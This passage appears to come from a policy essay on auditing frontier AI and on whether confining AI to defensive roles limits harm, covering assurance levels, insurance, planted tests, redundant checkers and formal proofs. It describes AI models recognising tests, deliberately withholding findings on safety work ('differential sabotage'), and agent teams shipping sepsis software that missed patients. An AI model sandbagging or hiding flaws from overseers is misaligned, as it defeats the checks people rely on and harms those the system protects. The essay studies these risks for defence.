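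*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) in effect replies that openness is not enough, because many details are properly confidential and outsiders would need expert help to interpret them. Cotra accepts that redactions and limited staff will prevent full openness. The disagreement is partly about whether openness or confidentiality should be the norm. In November readers had little to use for Cotra's third purpose, because they could not compare METR's conclusions with most of the evidence that mattered. They could see that METR was frank about its uncertainty, but that did not show whether it had read the data correctly.

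### Who would choose, pay and check the assessor

Anthropic currently decides which evaluators to admit. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that elects most of the company's board, can now request an external review of a risk report, but did not do so for this one. Three broader proposals would change this arrangement.

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI assurance levels, which show how much an auditor was able to check. At level 1, which matches the best current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. At level 2, the auditor sees more confidential information, relies less on the company's statements and examines the whole organisation. At level 4, the auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for advanced developers generally and level 2 soon for the leaders. They also propose that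 an audit's conclusions lapse under stated conditions, such as when a new model makes them out of date.

In the second approach, the government would set safety goals and license private verifiers to certify whether developers meet them. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026. It would require the largest developers to retain licensed verifiers, who would audit their risk management and report to federal overseers. Connecticut has already passed a law for a pilot scheme with up to five verifiers. Supporters of this approach argue that legislators understand AI less well than developers do, and that fixed rules would soon be out of date.

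The essay favours compulsory liability insurance. Insurers would have a reason to assess the danger carefully, because they would lose their own money if they underestimated it.

| Arrangement | Who would choose the assessor | Who would pay | Who would check the assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's November reviews | Anthropic, with METR's agreement | METR, apart from free use of Anthropic's models | Readers, as far as redactions allow |
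| Assurance levels | Probably the developer, on standard terms that discourage shopping around | Not settled; the authors want alternatives to payment by the developer | A body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation |
| Licensed verifiers | Usually the developer, from those with a licence | Usually the developer | The government that grants the licence |
| Compulsory insurance | Probably the developer, among willing insurers | The developer, through its premiums | Insurance regulators, and the insurer's own losses |

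Brundage and colleagues say that assurance levels 3 and 4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible, so no audit could yet rule out serious deception by a developer. Until they are, people might treat a level 1 or 2 audit as a pass mark, as investors did with unqualified audit opinions. The proposed supervisor of AI auditors resembles the American board that inspects company auditors. That board exposes weak audits but has not ended them.

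Licensed verifiers would compete for business from the developers they are supposed to judge, and AI Frontiers argues that this could reward low standards. Licensing does little to prevent this, as Gujarat's accredited pollution auditors showed. The government could instead assign verifiers at random and pay them centrally, as in the Gujarat trial, but few organisations are yet qualified to do this work.

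Insurance works badly for catastrophes because an insurer cannot lose more than it has. Suppose a developer's models have a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage, and its insurer has $10 billion. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but the insurer's expected loss is at most $10 million, so it has a financial reason to care about only 1 percent of the harm. The insurer could also collect premiums for decades before learning that it had misjudged the risk. According to Brundage and colleagues, some insurers have already asked governments to let them exclude AI risks. Insurers would have better reasons to investigate smaller and more frequent harms, such as data breaches, where claims would soon reveal a bad assessment.

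## Whether limiting an AI to defence limits the harm it can do

Many proposals for using AI safely would give it defensive work, such as finding flaws in software, watching networks for attacks or screening for disease. An AI with such a job might seem to pose little risk, even if nobody is sure of its motives. The argument has four steps:

1. An AI that only looks for dangers and reports them cannot attack anyone.
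2. If it misses a danger, people are no worse off than they were without it.
3. The worst it can do is therefore to be useless.
4. So people can safely use it with weaker alignment, meaning less assurance that it will behave as they intend, than an AI with wider powers would need.

Different writers defend parts of this argument, usually with reservations. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world and estimate probabilities but pursue no goals. It could serve as a guardrail, blocking another AI's proposed action if the estimated chance of harm was too high. They argue that understanding is intrinsically safer than acting, but they do not accept a less well-aligned guardrail. They want it to be honest and to judge how reliable its estimates are.

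Carlsmith accepts a lower standard for some AIs. His *AI for AI safety* recommends using AI for safety work while it is in a "sweet spot", capable enough to help a great deal but unable to disempower humanity. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, he worries less about strange motives in AIs of intermediate ability than in more powerful ones. His main reason is that nobody needs to build AIs whose long-term goals would still be safe if pursued as hard as possible. That reason would apply to an AI in any job, defensive or not.

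Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum blockchain, wants society to develop defensive technology faster than offensive technology, a policy he calls d/acc. In *d/acc* (2025), he says the aim is to keep people safe without assuming that good people or good AIs are in charge. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) rejects a plan based on a similar hope, that an AI that only does research should be easier to make safe because its task is narrower.

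### Whether a defensive AI is unable to attack

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) includes "total inability to cause a catastrophe" among the arguments a developer could make for an AI's safety. Giving an AI a defensive job does not make it unable to cause one. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a report from the American think tank CSIS, describes how Anthropic's Mythos could both find and exploit unknown flaws in essential software. Such a model would still be able to exploit flaws even if its operator asked it only to find them.

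*An AI defense-offense symmetry thesis* proposes that an AI defending people indefinitely against misaligned AI would need broadly all of its opponent's capabilities. The essay supports this with analogies but does not claim to prove it. The thesis is more plausible for an AI that has to outwit an opponent than for one that reads mammograms, because a system can detect some dangers without being able to cause them, as a smoke alarm does with fire.

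Restricting what an AI can reach limits harm more reliably than restricting it to defence. A company could run a flaw-finding AI on a copy of its code, without a network connection, and let it produce only a report. Many defenders want AI to do more than report flaws. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *To defend against malicious AI* (2025) calls for AI that monitors, detects and responds in real time, and "can fight back". An AI that can disconnect a power station to stop an attack can also disconnect it by mistake. CSIS reports that attackers have already turned some AI defences against their owners.

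Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that even an AI that only answers questions affects the world through the people who act on its answers. For example, a prediction that a bank will fail can start a run that makes it fail. To prevent such effects, they suggest asking the AI for the probability of an event in an imagined world where nobody sees the answer. A second copy of the AI would then judge whether releasing the answer could do harm.

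These measures would make it harder for an AI to steer people, but they do not prevent it from giving a false all-clear in good faith. Bengio and colleagues suggest a stricter threshold for blocking actions when the AI is unsure. That helps only if the AI detects its own uncertainty. They concede that no feasible amount of computing can guarantee that the AI has considered every plausible theory. It might therefore confidently approve an action because it has not considered a theory that predicts harm.

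### When a failure leaves people worse off

Suppose a water company installs 1,000 software updates a year, and ten of them contain a serious flaw. Its engineers review every update and find six of the ten flaws. Each flaw they miss costs $1 million on average, so the company loses $4 million a year. It then buys an AI that finds 70 percent of serious flaws and is as likely to find one the engineers missed as one they found.

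If the engineers keep reviewing every update as carefully as before, only flaws that both they and the AI miss get through. That averages 1.2 flaws a year (10 × 0.4 × 0.3), at a cost of $1.2 million. If the AI stops finding anything, the engineers still find six of the ten flaws, and the loss returns to $4 million. The argument is right in this case, because even at worst the AI leaves losses no higher than they were without it.

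Suppose instead that the company stops reviewing updates the AI has passed. Three flaws a year get through, which is still an improvement, and the engineers have more time for other work. But if the AI stops finding flaws, all ten get through and the company loses $10 million.

In another version, the company keeps the reviews, but its engineers get little practice because the AI finds most flaws before they do. After a few years they can find only three flaws in ten. The decline is hard to notice while the AI works, because only 2.1 flaws a year get through. If the AI fails, or the company loses confidence in it and switches it off, seven a year get through, because losing the AI does not restore the engineers' skills.

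Finally, suppose the engineers stay careful and skilled, but the company, reassured by the AI's clean reports, lets staff operate its pumps over the internet. A missed flaw now costs $5 million, because an attacker can do more with it. The company loses $6 million a year even though the AI works as advertised. Remote operation might be worth the extra $4.8 million, but a company that believed the AI found every flaw would not know about this added loss.

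| The company's response to the AI | Yearly loss while the AI works | Yearly loss if the AI finds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps every review | $1.2 million | $4 million |
| Stops reviewing what the AI passes | $3 million | $10 million |
| Keeps reviews, but its engineers lose skill | $2.1 million | $7 million |
| Keeps reviews, but takes more risk | $6 million | $20 million |

Without the AI, the loss was $4 million. The AI has the same powers in every row, and the harm always has a limit, but that limit depends on how people respond to the AI.

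These figures are invented, and how quickly the engineers lose skill is especially uncertain. Carlsmith lists complacency among the possible drawbacks of using AI for safety work, along with "harmful delegation", in which well-behaved AIs leave people more dependent and with a weaker grasp of what is happening. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* predicts that, as AIs become more capable, organisations will find it increasingly uncompetitive not to defer to them. A water company that still reviews every update may have higher costs than one that does not.

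Buterin imagines a pandemic in 2042 that illustrates the difference between adding a defence and relying on one. Air filters run everywhere, whatever anyone believes about the virus. Pocket air testers also detect the virus, and about 60 percent of people wear a mask if the tester beeps and stay home if they test positive. If the testers missed a new strain, the filters would still work, but people who would otherwise have worn masks as a precaution might go without.

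People can also rely on a defence that does not exist yet. Cotra told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that AI developers and charitable funders should be ready to turn AI towards defensive work once it begins to accelerate AI research. But she warned that AI may not be good at that work in time, so she suggested that people specialise now in what AI is likely to find hardest, such as stockpiling vaccines and protective equipment, which takes years. A government that skipped the stockpile because it expected AI to design a defence later would be giving up a precaution on the basis of a forecast.

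### Acting on alarms but giving silence no weight

The simplest remedy is to investigate whatever the AI reports and otherwise act as if it were not there. The water company does this when it keeps every review. A false all-clear cannot harm people who follow this rule strictly, though they can still lose time to false alarms.

The rule is expensive because it gives up the savings that often justify buying the AI. It is also hard to follow. The students in the flight simulation knew that their gauges were always right, yet they missed many events when the computer did not alert them. An engineer with 1,000 updates to review will probably spend less time on those the AI has passed, whatever the official policy.

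Some decisions have to give weight to the absence of warning signs. In a plan on its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic describes testing a model for signs of misalignment, returning to an earlier stage of training if it finds any, and repeating this until the model appears well aligned. It then begins to release the model. If Anthropic gave no weight to finding no warning signs, it could never release a model.

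A pass is also weaker evidence if the developer repeated the test until a model passed. Suppose a training method always produces misaligned models, and the tests catch 80 percent of them. If a developer makes ten attempts and the results are independent, the chance that at least one misaligned model passes is 89 percent (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Anthropic's plan partly allows for this by calling for a change of approach if attempts keep failing in consistent ways, and for substantial monitoring after release.

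### What planted tests can show about an AI

People need to know how often an assessor misses threats before they can decide how much weight to give it when it raises no alarm. In the 2015 tests, American airport screeners missed 67 of 70 planted items. If those 70 attempts were a random sample, the true miss rate was probably between 88 and 99 percent. This small test was enough to reveal the problem because the screeners did so badly. Showing that an assessor rarely misses threats takes far more tests. Even if it catches every planted threat, it must be tested on about 300 of them to give 95 percent confidence that its miss rate is at most 1 percent, and on about 3,000 for 0.1 percent.

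Airport inspectors would struggle to stage 3,000 attempts, but an AI can examine 3,000 flawed programs without tiring. Testers can also run the same model on the same program again, or change one detail to see whether the answer changes. No human assessor could go through so much testing, and this is probably AI's greatest advantage as an assessor.

The test result applies only to flaws like the planted ones. Suppose an AI misses 1 percent of the flaws that resemble its tests and 90 percent of those that do not. If a fifth of real flaws are unfamiliar, it misses about 19 percent overall. The share of unfamiliar flaws may also grow. In *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, Schneier expects AI to clear away obvious flaws first and treats its ability to find subtle ones as an open question. As people fix the easy flaws, a test based on last year's flaws will overstate how many of the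 remaining ones the AI can find.

Attackers also adapt to detectors. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that techniques for making machine-learning defences harder to deceive often make them less accurate. The detector that scores best on ordinary threats may therefore do worst against a determined attacker. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) says there is still no widely accepted way to measure how well AI performs defensive work, so buyers cannot compare detectors by a standard miss rate.

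A model may also recognise a test, as some airport staff recognised the role players sent to test them. Suppose a model misses 1 percent of the threats it recognises as tests and 20 percent of all others, including real ones. If it recognises 90 percent of the tests, its measured miss rate is 2.9 percent, about a seventh of its miss rate for real threats. Testers can reduce this underestimate by mixing planted threats into ordinary work and copying real cases closely, but they cannot easily tell how many tests the model still recognises.

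The danger is greater if the model has a reason to do worse on some tasks than on others. Carlsmith calls one form of this "differential sabotage", in which power-seeking AIs do worse on safety work than on other work. Cotra also considers it plausible that misaligned AIs would help with AI research but deliberately withhold help with alignment or defence against biological weapons. A flaw-finding AI of this kind could report 999 of 1,000 flaws, withhold the one that mattered to it, and still have an excellent average score. To catch it, testers would have to guess what kinds of flaw it might want to hide and plant many of them.

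### Why more AI checkers may add little

A second assessor can find flaws the first one missed if it makes different mistakes, but copies of the same model often make the same mistakes. Suppose a model cannot detect 10 percent of flaws and misses 10 percent of the rest at random. One copy misses 19 percent. Ten copies working separately still miss about 10 percent, because repetition removes only the random errors. Ten assessors that each missed 19 percent, but with fully independent errors, would together miss about one flaw in 16 million.

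A mediocre checker of a different kind can therefore be more useful than many copies of a good one. If the company pairs one copy of the model with a tool that misses half of all flaws, independently of the model, the two together miss 9.5 percent, slightly fewer than the ten copies miss. CSET recommends using different kinds of safeguards, including some that do not use machine learning, because many defenders depend on the same datasets and tools.

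Checkers can also rely on the same evidence. The National Academies expect AI eventually to run a continuous defence that uses one constantly updated picture of a system to find flaws, detect attacks and respond to them. This could help defenders act faster, but if an attacker corrupted the shared picture, every layer could falsely indicate that all was well, as the screens and alarms at Natanz did. Detecting replayed data helps against only one form of such corruption.

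Agents in a team may also check less than one agent working alone. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to build software that would decide which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treating only 27 of the 28 sepsis cases among the 100 test patients would have brought the average cost to $1,445, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up.

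The researchers gave the task either to one agent or to a manager and eight coders, all running on the same model, and ran each arrangement about 30 times. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was on average 59 percentage points lower for software built by teams than for software built by a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for the next two models and about 5 or less for the two least capable.

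Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished software on real data, and so less likely to notice that it missed sick patients. When they did notice, they were less likely to fix it. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. The difference fell to 4 points once the researchers controlled for whether anyone had tested the software, noticed the harm and tried to fix it.

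Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the researchers told reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. The most reliable remedy was a written safety specification combined with a "safety lead", one agent responsible for the safety of the finished software and free to change any part of it. A safety lead without the specification worked only in some cases. In the similar failure of the Nimrod safety case, three organisations each left the checking to another.

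Another Claude model judged from the transcripts whether agents had tested the software. It knew how each run had turned out, which may have biased its judgments. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, and diffusion of responsibility explained the results less well. A buyer therefore cannot predict how safely a team will behave from tests of one agent, or even from tests of the same team on a different task.

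### All-clears that carry a proof

An AI can sometimes support its all-clear with a mathematical proof that a program has a certain property. Engineers first write a specification, an exact statement of what the program must always or never do. The AI then writes a proof that the program meets it, and a small, well-tested program checks every step. The engineers have to trust the specification and the checker but not the AI, because the checker rejects a faulty proof whether the AI lied or made a mistake.

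This comes closer than any other remedy to making it safe to rely on a misaligned assessor. Carlsmith suggests that AI might radically improve computer security if it could formally verify enough of the world's code. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) makes a related case for controlling AI agents with fixed logical rules. Training a model to behave well, or having another model watch it, makes violations less likely but cannot rule them out. A fixed rule can guarantee, for example, that a customer service agent never refunds more than the customer paid.

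A proof guarantees only what its specification states. Suppose an AI proves that a pump controller will always open a relief valve when its pressure reading exceeds 8 bar. If someone falsifies the reading, the pipe can burst even though the program works exactly as proved. Bengio and colleagues doubt that anyone can formally define the difference between right and wrong conduct without listing every possible case. Proofs therefore suit narrow properties such as memory use or access rights better than a general claim that an AI will do no harm. If engineers also ask an AI to write the specification, they again have to trust the AI.

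There is also a mathematical limit on guardrails that decide which programs a computer may run. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that no algorithm can block every program with a given dangerous behaviour while letting every other program through. Such an algorithm would be a general method for deciding which programs are dangerous, and no such method can exist. A finite list of banned programs fails too, because there are infinitely many dangerous ones.

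Despite the paper's title, some particular programs can still be proved safe. A guardrail could allow only programs that come with a valid proof of safety. It would stop every program that violates the specification, but it would also reject some harmless programs that nobody had managed to prove safe. That may be worthwhile for a power station, but a company that installs 1,000 updates a year might soon start making exceptions for programs without a proof.

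### How much alignment a defensive AI needs

People can use a poorly aligned AI to look for dangers without trusting it if they check what it reports and keep their other precautions, or if they accept an all-clear only with a proof. A company that cancels its own reviews and relies on the AI instead needs it to report every important finding, including any it might otherwise hide. Redwood Research says deferring to AIs is safe only if they are not scheming against the people who defer to them. Limiting an AI's job to defence does not help to meet that condition.

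Like an auditor or a rating agency, the company that sells an AI can lose fees by giving bad news, even though the AI itself has none to lose. Customers notice false alarms every day but may not notice a missed threat for years, so the developer has a commercial reason to make its product raise fewer alarms. Buyers could counter this by having someone independent of the developer plant the tests and publish the miss rate.
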